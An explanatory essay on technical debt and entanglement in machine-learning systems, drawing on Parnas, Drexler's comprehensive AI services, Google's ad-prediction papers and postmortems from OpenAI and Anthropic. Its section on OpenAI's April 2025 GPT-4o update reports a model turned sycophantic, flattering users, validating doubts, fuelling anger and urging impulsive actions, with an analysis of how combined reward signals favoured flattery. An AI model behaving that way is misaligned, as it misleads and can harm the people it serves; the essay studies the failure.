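# Technical debt and entanglement in machine-learning systems, and what they show about AI built from separate parts

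## Technical debt, modules and the claim that AI built from parts stays manageable

Technical debt is the future maintenance cost that a software team takes on when it chooses a quick solution now. The idea comes from ordinary programming, where the standard protection is to divide a program into modules that engineers can write, test and change one at a time. Engineers who run machine-learning systems report a kind of debt that modules do less to prevent. Some parts of these systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and a change to one input or one model can alter what the others do. This matters beyond maintenance because some writers expect advanced AI to consist of many cooperating components rather than one large model, and they count on this arrangement to keep it understandable and open to correction.

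A model, in this field, is a program that turns inputs into a prediction using numbers that no programmer chose by hand. Suppose a restaurant wants to estimate how long each delivery will take. The facts it feeds in, such as the distance in kilometres and whether it is raining, are the features. In the simplest kind of model each feature has a weight, a number that multiplies it, and the estimate is a sum:

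minutes = 10 + 3 × distance + 5 × rain

where rain is 1 on a wet day and 0 on a dry one. Training is the procedure that finds the 10, the 3 and the 5. A program runs through thousands of past deliveries, compares the model's estimate with the time each one really took, and adjusts the numbers until the errors are small. Neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, follow the same principle with millions or billions of weights, and nobody can tell from a single weight what it contributes.

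A good score on the training data proves little, since the model may only have fitted the quirks of those particular deliveries. Engineers therefore set some records aside before training and score the model on them afterwards, which is called the held-out test. Because roads and couriers change, they also retrain the model from time to time on newer data, which can change every weight, including those of features that have stayed the same. Any part of a system that gets its behaviour through training is a learned component. The held-out test scores one model on one set of records and does not cover other programs that use the model's output.

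### Debt and modules in ordinary software

The debt metaphor comes from Cunningham (1992), *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a short experience report on a program that a small team at Wyatt Software built for managers of short-term securities. The team kept rewriting the program's mature sections as they went. Cunningham compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds development if the team soon pays it back with a rewrite, but every minute spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest, and enough unpaid debt can bring a whole engineering organization to a standstill. He credited the modularity of his object-oriented program with absorbing the massive revisions that a changing market demanded, but warned that unconsolidated code could stall a team whether the code was "object-oriented or otherwise". *Managing Technical Debt*, a later article in *Communications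 of the ACM*, extends the term to the many shortcuts, some of them sensible, that teams take under pressure.

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, listed the benefits programmers expected from modules: separate groups could work with little communication, engineers could change one module drastically without changing the others, and a reader could study the system one module at a time. He also quoted a 1970 textbook on a further benefit, that maintainers could trace errors to specific modules and so narrow their search. Parnas did not dispute these aims, but he pointed out that the systems most often cited as problems were already highly modular. He argued that the benefits depended on how the designer divided the system into modules.

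Parnas's example is a small indexing program that reads lines of text, produces every version of each line that results from repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. He divided it into modules in two ways. The first division follows the flowchart, with one module each for reading, shifting, sorting and printing. These modules all work directly on the same tables in memory, where the text is packed four characters to a machine word. In the second division, only a line-storage module deals with how the text is stored in memory. Other modules get a character by calling a function with the line, word and position.

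Suppose the designer stops packing the characters. Under the first division every module has to change, because every module reads the packed format, while under the second only the line storage module changes. Parnas called the principle behind the second division information hiding. Each module hides one design decision, and the others depend only on its interface, the set of functions and guarantees it provides. He noted that the two programs might even be identical once assembled. The two divisions differ in how much each module depends on the inner workings of the others, which determines how far an edit spreads.

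He advised against making each processing step a module, although most programmers worked that way and many AI pipelines are built roughly that way today (one part searches, the next writes, another checks). He also found a mistake in his own better design, which shows that an interface can reveal too much even when a careful person designs it by hand. The interface to its shifting module specified the order in which the shifted lines would be delivered. No other module strictly needed that order, and specifying it ruled out some later redesigns.

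### The claim for AI systems

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, makes the fullest argument for carrying this tradition over to advanced AI. Drexler proposed picturing advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing collection of systems that each perform a task, rather than as a single agent pursuing its own goals. The tasks include translation, design, criticism of other systems' proposals and the building of new services. General ability would belong to the collection as a whole.

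Drexler places these services in the tradition of encapsulation, abstraction and modularity, which he says have made complex software possible to design, analyse and reuse, and he expects these patterns to scale to services of superhuman ability. In a passage on safety guidelines he argues that modular architectures make systems more understandable and predictable, because engineers can design, test and upgrade distinct parts more easily than an undifferentiated system. In a footnote he addresses the worry that the parts may themselves be neural networks that nobody can read, writing that opacity in a component is compatible with effective transparency in the system. The footnote is attached to a remark about research and development, whose component tasks people can inspect, but the point readily extends to other systems. An overseer who cannot read a translation network's weights can still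 see which text went in, what came out and where it went next. Drexler adds that a complex task keeps its structure when it is folded into one black box, but nobody can see that structure.

Drexler's evidence in these passages comes mainly from software engineering, where people wrote the rules inside most of the modules. Builders of language-model applications have since made a similar case from their own practice. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, a post on Berkeley's AI research blog, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) define a compound AI system as one that tackles a task with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to models, search tools and ordinary code. They argue that control and trust are easier to improve with systems than with models alone. Training influences a neural network but can hardly guarantee that it will avoid a given behaviour, whereas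 a developer can filter its output or connect it to a search tool so that its answers come with citations.

That claim is narrower than Drexler's. A filter adds control whether or not the parts are independent, and the same post gives reasons to doubt that they are. Zaharia and colleagues write that developers often have to optimize the components together to get the best quality, so that the language model writes searches that suit a particular search engine and the search engine returns results that suit that language model. They leave open how to debug a system that takes a varying number of steps, and they mention research in which a chatbot with a content filter had security weaknesses that the individual models did not. A year later, the survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) still listed mismatched interfaces, inconsistent data formats and brittle chains of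 tools among the causes of failure in real applications.

The strongest wording comes from a governance proposal, *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025). Its third criterion requires every AI component to be replaceable and independently testable, with no hidden dependencies and no side effects on other components, so that operators can update or substitute one without affecting the others. The requirement is clear, but stating it does not show that learned components can meet it.

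### An awkward citation

Drexler supports his passage on modular architectures with a Google paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). He quotes Sculley, Holt and colleagues' remark that machine-learning code makes up only a small fraction of a real-world machine-learning system and that the infrastructure around it is vast and complex. The quotation is accurate and shows that such systems have many parts, but not that the parts are easy to keep separate. Sculley and colleagues argue at length that learned components erode the boundaries between modules, because a model mixes its input signals and changing one can alter how it uses all the others. They also criticize the infrastructure, much of which they describe as code that only moves data into and out of the models, and they trace a good deal of the technical debt to it.

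Still, the two texts partly agree. Sculley and colleagues accept that strong boundaries make ordinary software maintainable, and some of their remedies are modular, such as wrapping a black-box package in a common interface. But they argue that it is hard to set boundaries around a learned component by specifying what it should do, because people turn to machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot write the desired behaviour down as rules. Parnas's own mistake illustrates a related difficulty. A programmer who uses a module can choose to rely only on what its interface guarantees, but a model trained on another part's output will fit whatever regularities that output has, including ones the interface doesn't guarantee.

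### Tasks that do not split

Another objection is that many complex tasks do not break down into separable subtasks, as Ngo (2019) argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. His example is writing the commentary itself. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on wide background knowledge, and he could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Drexler's report has a partial answer, which is that many bodies of knowledge have little to do with one another. For example, people learn organic chemistry and financial management separately and lose nothing by it. Both observations seem right about the tasks they use as examples.

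Ngo allows that a very capable AI could be modular, but he denies that it would be competitive if people had to specify what each module does and how the modules connect, or even had to be able to understand the arrangement, because training the whole system without such constraints tends to produce better results. One of Drexler's own examples fits this rather well. In a translation system he describes, a managing component sends sentence fragments to a few "experts" chosen from a pool of thousands, and the experts specialized during training without anyone assigning them roles. The system therefore divides labour without giving engineers a list of what each expert does.

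Later practice partly supports both sides. One language model now does many tasks that Drexler's picture would have divided among separate services, as Ngo's argument about shared faculties would suggest. But Zaharia and colleagues reported that 60% of the language-model applications examined by their co-workers at the software company Databricks used some form of retrieval (fetching documents for the model to work from), and 30% used chains of several steps. People do build AI from parts that they chose and connected themselves. Ngo's objection does not settle how those systems behave once they are running.

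### Three properties to check

In these arguments, "modular" covers several claims, and one may be true of a system when another is not. It helps to state each claim separately, in a form that someone could check against a particular case.

A system is separable if a change to one part stays local, meaning that every other part still does its own job as well as before without being edited or retrained. The change can still affect the system's final output, since a part whose changes never reached the output would have no purpose.

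A system is analyzable if engineers can trace a failure of the whole to the part that caused it. The relevant evidence is whether they did so from the system's own records, how long it took, and whether changing the suspected part ended the failure. *SETA* (2026) treats each component as a state in a network, runs the system on an original input and altered versions of it, and marks whether each component's output stayed consistent with the reference run. It then counts the deviations over many runs and converts them into a coefficient that estimates each component's share in the system's failures. Such a method probably works best when one part misbehaves. It provides less evidence when two parts each behave consistently but do not fit together. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports this pattern in a small and partly anonymized set of 150 incidents.

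The last property, being independently correctable, is the most demanding. Call the part with the fault F and the part that uses its output G, and let Q(F, G) be the score of the whole system on a held-out test. Let F′ be a repaired version that does better than F on F's own test. The system is independently correctable at that point if

Q(F′, G) > Q(F, G)

with G left exactly as it was. If the score rises only after engineers retrain G as well, the repair took two changes. If Q(F′, G) comes out lower than Q(F, G), mending the part has damaged the whole.

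All of this can happen in the delivery model. Suppose the restaurant gets its distances from a map service that overstates each one by 20%. Training has compensated for the error without anyone noticing, so the weight of 3 minutes per reported kilometre gives good estimates. A true distance of 10 km is reported as 12, and on a dry day the model predicts 46 minutes, which is about right. Then someone compares the map with the real streets, finds the error at once and corrects it. The map is now more accurate, but the model receives 10 instead of 12 and predicts 40 minutes, which is six minutes too low. Engineers could analyze the fault, but they could not correct it independently, because correcting the map made the model's estimates worse. Retraining the model once fixes the estimates. That is a small job if the same team owns the map and the model, and a much larger one if the map's owner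 does not know who else is using it.

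## Google's prediction systems: why changing one input changes the whole model

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes Google's system for predicting clicks on search advertisements. Like the delivery model, it was a weighted sum of features, but it had billions of weights. When someone searched, a matching step picked candidate ads by their keywords, and an auction then decided which of them to show, in what order and at what price. The auction used the advertisers' bids and the model's estimate of the probability that the user would click each ad. The model made many billions of these estimates a day and kept learning from new clicks. Google had hundreds of active models drawing on thousands of input signals, such as the words in an ad, and a team could easily depend on a signal that another team had built and could change.

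Seven of the ten engineers who wrote the 2015 paper that Drexler quotes had also worked on *Ad Click Prediction*. Their warning first appeared in December 2014, in *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, which Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014) presented at a NIPS workshop on software engineering. They wrote that applying machine learning makes it remarkably easy to run up massive maintenance costs. A month later, KDnuggets' *The High Cost of Maintaining Machine Learning Systems* (2015) described the work as a position paper, a label that also fits the longer 2015 version. That version appeared in the main proceedings of NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the largest conferences in the field. The first reviewer, whose comments the conference published, found it thought-provoking and said that its subject should be of great concern to machine-learning researchers.

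### How training entangles the inputs

Sculley and colleagues called the mixing of input signals entanglement and summed up its effect as the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They applied it to adding, removing or altering a feature, and also to the settings engineers choose before training, the selection of training data and "essentially every other possible tweak".

When one feature changes, the other weights move because of the way training adjusts them. The ad model adds up the contributions of all the features present, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and turns the sum into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Once the user has clicked (y = 1) or not clicked (y = 0), training shifts each weight against the error, by an amount proportional to

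(p − y) × xᵢ

The training updates for all the features present share the factor p − y, which depends on all their weights at once. Suppose the contributions add up to −3, which gives a click probability of about 0.047. An engineer changes one signal so that its contribution rises by 1, which raises the sum to −2 and the probability to 0.119. If the user does not click, training pushes down every weight involved about two and a half times as hard as before, including the weights of signals the engineer did not change.

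A smaller case shows where the weights end up. Suppose a model has to estimate a quantity s that varies around zero with variance 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). It never receives s itself, only two features that each equal s plus some independent noise. Call the noise variances a and b. If the model's estimate is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its average squared error is

error = (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + a·w₁² + b·w₂²

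The first term is the part of the signal that the weights miss or exaggerate, and the other two are the noise they let in. The error is smallest when

w₁ = (1/a) ÷ (1 + 1/a + 1/b)

with the same formula for w₂ except that 1/b stands on top. Both a and b appear in the denominator, so the best weight for one feature depends on how noisy the other one is. Now let both noise variances be 1 at the start, and let an engineer cut the noise in the first feature to 0.25.

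| | Weight of feature 1 | Weight of feature 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| After the change, old weights | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| After the change, weights refitted | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0.17 |

The second feature has lost half its weight although nobody edited it, and its usefulness has fallen even further. Before the change, dropping the feature and refitting the model would have raised the error from 0.33 to 0.50. After it, the same deletion raises the error only from 0.17 to 0.20, so four fifths of the feature's benefit has gone. This is probably the most practical meaning of Sculley and colleagues' remark that entanglement makes it impossible to isolate improvements. A feature's builders cannot measure its value once and write it down, because that value depends on what else the model receives.

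The same example also shows that a change can alter a model's best weights, as CACE holds, without doing harm. With the cleaner feature, the old model's error fell from 0.33 to 0.25 before anyone refitted it, which is half of the available gain. The repair passed the test of independent correction because reducing noise leaves the feature's scale alone. The corrected map also changed the best weights, but it failed the test and did harm because it changed the scale of a feature when the old weights were fitted to the old scale.

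### How far the coupling reaches

McMahan and colleagues, also at Google, had already published a counterexample to the claim by Sculley and colleagues that "No inputs are ever really independent". They imagined a model that estimates the chance of heads for ten coins, where each round flips one coin and only that coin's feature is present. The model then consists of ten separate problems, so new data about one coin doesn't affect the weights of the other nine. The ad model lies between the coins and the two-feature case. It might have billions of features, but a typical event involved only hundreds of them, and in some models half the features occurred just once in the training set. Two features affect each other directly only when they occur together, though they can also affect each other through a third that occurs with both.

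McMahan and colleagues tested a way to save memory, and the result also bears on how strong this coupling is. They often wanted to compare many versions of a model that differed only by small groups of features. Normally each version would be trained with its own weights, but they stored one shared weight per feature. At each step, the program calculated a new value for the weight from each version that used the feature, then stored the average. If adding a few features drastically changed the right weights for all the rest, this method should have spoiled the comparison. The versions' relative performance was nearly identical to that under separate training, with about a tenth of the memory use. This suggests that for small changes in this very sparse model the entanglement was real but mild. It is weaker evidence about large changes, or about neural networks, in which many more inputs interact.

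The same paper contains smaller signs of CACE. The best value for one constant in the learning rate, which controls how far each weight moves after an event, varied "a fair bit" with the features and the data. When the team rescaled its inputs to a common size, early tests showed small gains, but these never became an overall improvement, and some results looked slightly worse. McMahan and colleagues thought the rescaling might have interacted with the learning rates and with the penalty that keeps weights small, both of which they had tuned for the old kind of input. This is a plausible case of one change disturbing settings elsewhere in the system.

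### Isolating models, and the trouble with ensembles

Sculley and colleagues offered two ways to manage entanglement. One is to train several models separately and combine their outputs in an ensemble. They recommended this where a problem splits naturally, for example into categories that do not overlap, so that each model handles its own part. In many ensembles, however, all the models answer the same question, and combining them works because they make different mistakes. Sculley and colleagues warned that improving one model in such an ensemble can make the whole less accurate if its remaining errors coincide more often with those of the others.

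Improving one model can make a system that combines several models less accurate. Suppose three models decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote. They are right 80%, 82% and 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right in 52.5% of cases and exactly two are right in another 37.8%, so the majority is right 90.2% of the time (after rounding), well above the best single model. An engineer then replaces the first model with one that is right 82% of the time but always gives the same answer as the second. The majority now always matches the second model's answer, so the system's accuracy drops to 82%.

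The third model is as accurate as before, but its vote no longer affects the result. Refitting does not help, because the system now has only two independent predictions. When they conflict, the best it can do is follow the more accurate one, which gives 82% again. In the two-feature example, retraining recovered the rest of the gain, but here the replacement destroyed information that the old ensemble had.

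Complete agreement is an extreme case, but partial agreement can also make the ensemble worse. If the new model were right 82% of the time and independent of the others, the majority would improve slightly, to 90.9%. If it matched the second model's output in about 7% of cases and predicted independently in the rest, the improvement would be gone, and with more copying the ensemble would be worse than before. The new model scores 82% on its own test in all these scenarios, so an engineer has to test the models together to tell them apart.

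The ad team had tried a kind of ensemble, training several models on overlapping subsets of the features and averaging their predictions. It hoped to get more stable estimates and to spread training over more machines. McMahan and colleagues scored models by a loss that reflects how often a model ranks an unclicked ad above a clicked one, and they considered a 1% reduction in that loss large. The averaged models did between 0.1% and 0.6% worse. This was not a direct test of the remedy, because the subsets overlapped and were not designed to keep changes apart. It does suggest that separation can reduce accuracy in a live system, which is a small-scale example of Ngo's point about modular AI.

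### Watching the predictions

The other remedy is to leave the entanglement in place and detect its effects when they occur. Sculley and colleagues pointed to a tool called GridViz, which McMahan and colleagues had described two years earlier. It displays a grid in which each row is a version of the model and each column is a slice of the data, such as a country or a search topic. Colour shows how much a version's score differs from that of a baseline model, and wider columns mark the slices that matter more. An engineer can use the grid to quickly find losses in particular countries that a small overall gain can hide.

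The scores came from progressive validation. The model had to predict each event before it could learn from it, so the team recorded that prediction and scored it against what the user did. Every event therefore served first as test data and then as training data, and the team could detect small differences because it never had to set any records aside. It compared versions only on the same data, because click rates vary by country and time of day.

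The grid gives engineers part of what analyzability requires. They can see that a change to one signal has made predictions worse for a given country, and they can usually undo the change. The grid does not show which of the shifted weights caused the problem, and in an entangled model there may be no single weight responsible. It also covers only the predictions of models someone has added to it, so other teams that use those predictions have to notice the effect themselves.

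### A boundary that engineers could specify

The strongest evidence for modularity in the Google papers concerns the connection between the model and the auction. McMahan and colleagues wrote that well-calibrated predictions allowed a "loosely coupled" design, in which people could improve the auction and the machine learning separately. A model is calibrated if its probabilities mean what they say: of all the ads to which it gives a 2% chance, about 2% get a click. Since predictions drifted from observed click rates for various reasons, the team could add a small correcting function after the model, for instance

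corrected p = γ × p^κ

and fit γ and κ to recent clicks. A more flexible version used a series of straight segments that never slope downwards, so that the order of the ads stayed the same. It removed much more of the bias at the high and low ends of the range.

Once the model's predictions are calibrated, the auction can use them as probabilities without any information about the model's features or weights. An engineer can state this requirement in a sentence and check it against the data. It resembles an interface in Parnas's sense, even though the component behind it is an entangled model with billions of weights. A part can therefore be entangled internally and still have a usable boundary.

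Calibration holds only on average, though, so two models can both be calibrated overall while one is badly wrong for a particular country. For this reason, the team aimed for calibration across many slices of the data. The auction also decides which ads people see, and so which clicks the model later learns from. McMahan and colleagues noted that because of this loop they could give no theoretical guarantee about the effect of calibration without strong extra assumptions. This is also an easy case, because the auction, unlike a learned component, does not adapt to the model's quirks.

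### Other kinds of debt, and five questions

Entanglement is one of many problems that Sculley and colleagues described. Others are stacks of models that correct one another's output (correction cascades), users of a model's output whom its owner doesn't know about (undeclared consumers), data sources that change or that the model hardly needs (data dependencies), and models that influence the data they later learn from (feedback loops). Around the models they found glue code, which fits general-purpose packages into a particular system, and pipeline jungles, which are tangled data preparation. They warned about old experimental branches left in the live program, and gave the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete code of this kind. Configuration files accumulate untested settings, and decision thresholds set by hand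 go out of date when the model retrains. The paper also lists weak tests of input data, results that nobody can reproduce, the overhead of running hundreds of models at once, and a strict separation between researchers and engineers.

For judging how much debt a system carries they proposed five questions:

- How easily can the team test an entirely new algorithm at full scale?
- What are all the data dependencies, counting the sources behind each source?
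- How precisely can the team measure the effect of a change?
- When engineers make one model or signal better, do any others get worse?
- How long does a newcomer need to learn the system?

Google's ad engineers had good answers to some of these questions. They used progressive validation to measure small effects, and an index of signals to find every model that used a signal before they withdrew it. The fourth question is the closest to independent correction, but neither the 2013 nor the 2015 paper reports how often improving one signal made something else worse.

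### What kind of evidence this is

The 2015 paper is an experience report and contains no incident counts, maintenance costs or comparisons between teams. Its best-known figure, that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code, has no data behind it. Sculley and colleagues acknowledged such limits, writing that technical debt has no strict metric that a team can track over time, that a team still moving quickly may be deep in debt, and that their paper owed a great deal to "accumulated folk wisdom" among colleagues. They ran some of the largest prediction systems in the world, so their testimony deserves weight, but it comes from one company and much of it probably reflects one kind of model.

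The claim about weights follows from the arithmetic of training, but the claim that maintenance costs are massive needs measurements to support it. It is also debatable whether entanglement counts as debt. *Technical Debt*, a textbook chapter, gives a common definition of debt as constructs that are convenient in the short term but make later changes costly or impossible. Glue code fits this definition well, as a team can rewrite it. But a team that takes no shortcuts will still get entangled weights, and it can't remove the entanglement without replacing the model.

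Five years later, a blogger who had worked at Google published a long critique, *Nitpicking Machine Learning Technical Debt* (2020). It calls the paper an opinion piece meant to attract attention and complains that people were citing it without checking which parts had aged. It objects that both remedies for entanglement fall short, because the outputs of an ensemble's members may be correlated and the data may have too many dimensions to visualize. Sculley and colleagues had already warned about correlated outputs. The blogger recommends explainable models such as decision trees where possible, but concedes that there was no settled answer for neural networks. Explainability helps with only part of the problem, since the two weights in the worked example are easy to read and still entangled. The post is more persuasive on tools. It concludes that the paper's optimism about tracking data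 dependencies was justified, because many products for doing so had since appeared. But it judges that the lack of abstractions, the standard ways of dividing up machine-learning code, had become much worse.

### Counting the debt that programmers admit

Researchers have since measured technical debt using the comments that programmers leave in their code. A comment such as "TODO: fix this properly" is called self-admitted technical debt because the person who took the shortcut has acknowledged it in writing. O'Brien and colleagues (2022) sorted such comments from machine-learning projects into 23 types. Bhatia and colleagues compared 318 machine-learning projects with 318 other projects and found twice the density of self-admitted debt in the machine-learning group. Programmers in that group also introduced and removed the debt much faster.

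In January 2026 Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, repeated that comparison and added projects built around large language models. They took 159 open-source projects of each kind, ran a program that recognizes admissions of debt over every comment, and found these shares:

| Kind of project | Comments flagged as admitted debt | Median days before the first one | Share later removed |
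|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model | 3.95% | 492 | 49.1% |
| Other machine-learning | 4.10% | 204 | 53.9% |
| Neither | 3.23% | 1,005 | 55.8% |

Machine-learning projects still had more admitted debt than ordinary software, but the ratio had fallen from 2 to 1.27. Selvanayagam and colleagues suggested that the field had matured. They also found that a file's first admission of debt was removed in fewer than 5% of cases in all three groups.

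These figures are less certain than their decimals suggest. When the researchers read 377 of the flagged comments from language-model projects by hand, 44% were not admissions of debt. They did not check the other two groups this way. If the program was wrong 44% of the time on machine-learning projects and only 30% of the time on ordinary ones, the difference between the two would disappear. The timings are also doubtful, because Selvanayagam and colleagues selected language-model projects developed since November 2022 and finished collecting them in early November 2025, yet they report a median wait of 1,144 days before a file's first admission, which is longer than those three years. They warn that the language-model projects are younger than the rest, which makes the effects of age and type hard to separate.

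A more basic difficulty with using studies of code comments to test the Google paper is that Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning's distinctive debt lies in the system and its data, where code-level methods miss it. A programmer can write a TODO next to a line that needs fixing, but when a change to one signal halves the weight of another, there is no such line to mark, and often nobody knows it has happened. The comments do record other kinds of dependence. Some of the new categories that Selvanayagam and colleagues identified consist of notes like "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated", where the programmer is waiting for someone else's library to change. The new categories made up 22.4% of the comments they classified, or 15% by another figure in the same paper.

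One result from Selvanayagam and colleagues seems to favour modularity. Among the stages of building a language-model system, deployment and monitoring accounted for 30% of the admitted debt and pretraining (the main training run) for 23%, compared with 8% for evaluation and 4% for alignment (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour). They attribute the low figures to simplicity and modularity, since engineers can edit an evaluation script without touching anything else. That may be right, but the percentages are based on the number of comments and aren't adjusted for how much code each stage contains. A stage with a few short scripts would have little admitted debt however its parts were connected.

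## OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o: separately tested changes that went wrong together

Selvanayagam and colleagues found little admitted debt in the alignment stage, but a failure in that stage forced OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI wrote that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

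On 29 April, OpenAI published a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had wanted to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective, and admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called the post "relatively thin". On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison compared it to a good post-mortem, the report engineers write after a service outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality.

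### What OpenAI changed and how it tested the result

OpenAI updates a model in ChatGPT by training it further. The model first learns from sample answers that people or other models wrote. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, and the training program scores its answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each score combines several reward signals for such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

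The April update combined several changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and more recent data. OpenAI described only one in any detail, a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI's teams test many such changes individually, merge them into a single model and then test that model, so they reviewed the combination before release.

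Tests on fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results, and these users seemed to like it. Some of the specialists who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI chose to release the update because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

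The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday the company began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How one reward can weaken another

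Suppose that training compares a candid answer with a flattering one. The main reward signal scores the candid answer 3 points higher. Engineers then add new signals, each of which prefers the flattering answer by 2 points and counts with a weight of 0.6. With n new signals, the candid answer leads by

lead = 3 − 0.6 × 2 × n

With one new signal, the candid answer leads by 1.8 points, and with two it leads by 0.6, so training still favours candour. With three, it trails by 0.6, and training favours flattery. The main signal is unchanged but no longer determines the outcome, which is an example of CACE ("changing anything changes everything") in the choice of rewards. An engineer who tried each new signal alone would have found the model as candid as before, and may have seen real gains on other tests.

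Real training involves many prompts, and the main signal will favour candour more strongly on some than on others. If candour's lead varies evenly between 0 and 6 points, one new signal tips a fifth of the answers towards flattery, two tip two fifths and three tip three fifths. The harm then adds up, and a good test of sycophancy would catch some of it in each change. If the lead is the same on every prompt, only a test of the combined changes can reveal the problem.

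OpenAI's explanation fits either pattern. It wrote that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI presented this as an "early assessment" of what "may have" happened, and it published no comparison of the update with versions that lacked one of the changes. It also said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but this is weak evidence because the tests did not measure sycophancy. One change could have caused most of the problem. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

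The A/B test probably had a related weakness. OpenAI judged users' reactions partly by thumbs ratings, which had also just become a reward in training, so a model that had learned to get users' approval would tend to do well on the test.

The rollback removed the whole update, including whatever was useful in it. Later figures suggest that the restored model was still fairly sycophantic. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor.

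### A habit that OpenAI did trace

OpenAI had more success with its models' habit of putting goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, which it explained a year later in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". Engineers compared training answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher.

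OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training. Developers also reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5.

This is entanglement inside one model, but engineers could still analyze it because a program can count the word "goblin" and the Nerdy setting provided a ready comparison. Sycophancy is harder to count. Even with these advantages, OpenAI first noticed the goblin pattern in November 2025 and found the link to the Nerdy setting only some months later, after GPT-5.4 had made it worse. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the root cause, so removing the reward came too late for that model. OpenAI instead added an instruction to its coding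 tool, Codex, to reduce mentions of goblins.

### Three faults in the software around Claude

Users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the software that runs the models on servers, not to training.

One was a routing error. Anthropic had configured some servers for a coming version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. From 5 August, the routing software sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to these servers by mistake, and the answers were worse. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic, which unintentionally raised the share of misrouted requests. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the original request, so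 some users got bad answers repeatedly.

The next fault began on 25 August, when engineers misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a person who asked a question in English could find Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer.

The remaining fault was older. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and other software then picks one of the more likely tokens at random. Some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different answers for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic added a workaround for the dropped tokens in December 2024. In August 2025 it found the mismatch in precision, rewrote the code and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate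 bug, which made a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results in certain configurations.

The restaurant's map had the same problem. The new code was more correct than the old, but the answers got worse because the old patch had been compensating for an error elsewhere. People had written all of this code by hand, so a part can't always be corrected independently, even when no learned component has adapted to its fault.

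The overlap slowed diagnosis because each fault affected different models and platforms at different rates. Some users got bad answers while others noticed nothing, and no single cause could explain all the reports. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited their access to the conversations that would have helped them. The approximate method failed or worked depending on which operations ran before it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic's quality tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which hides faults in the surrounding software.

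### Settings, caching and prompts in coding tools

Anthropic received another series of complaints in spring 2026, this time about Claude Code, its programming assistant. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on 23 April, again gave three causes. On 4 March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses made the program look frozen. In its tests, medium reasoning had slightly lowered quality and greatly reduced the delay. Users preferred the higher quality, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

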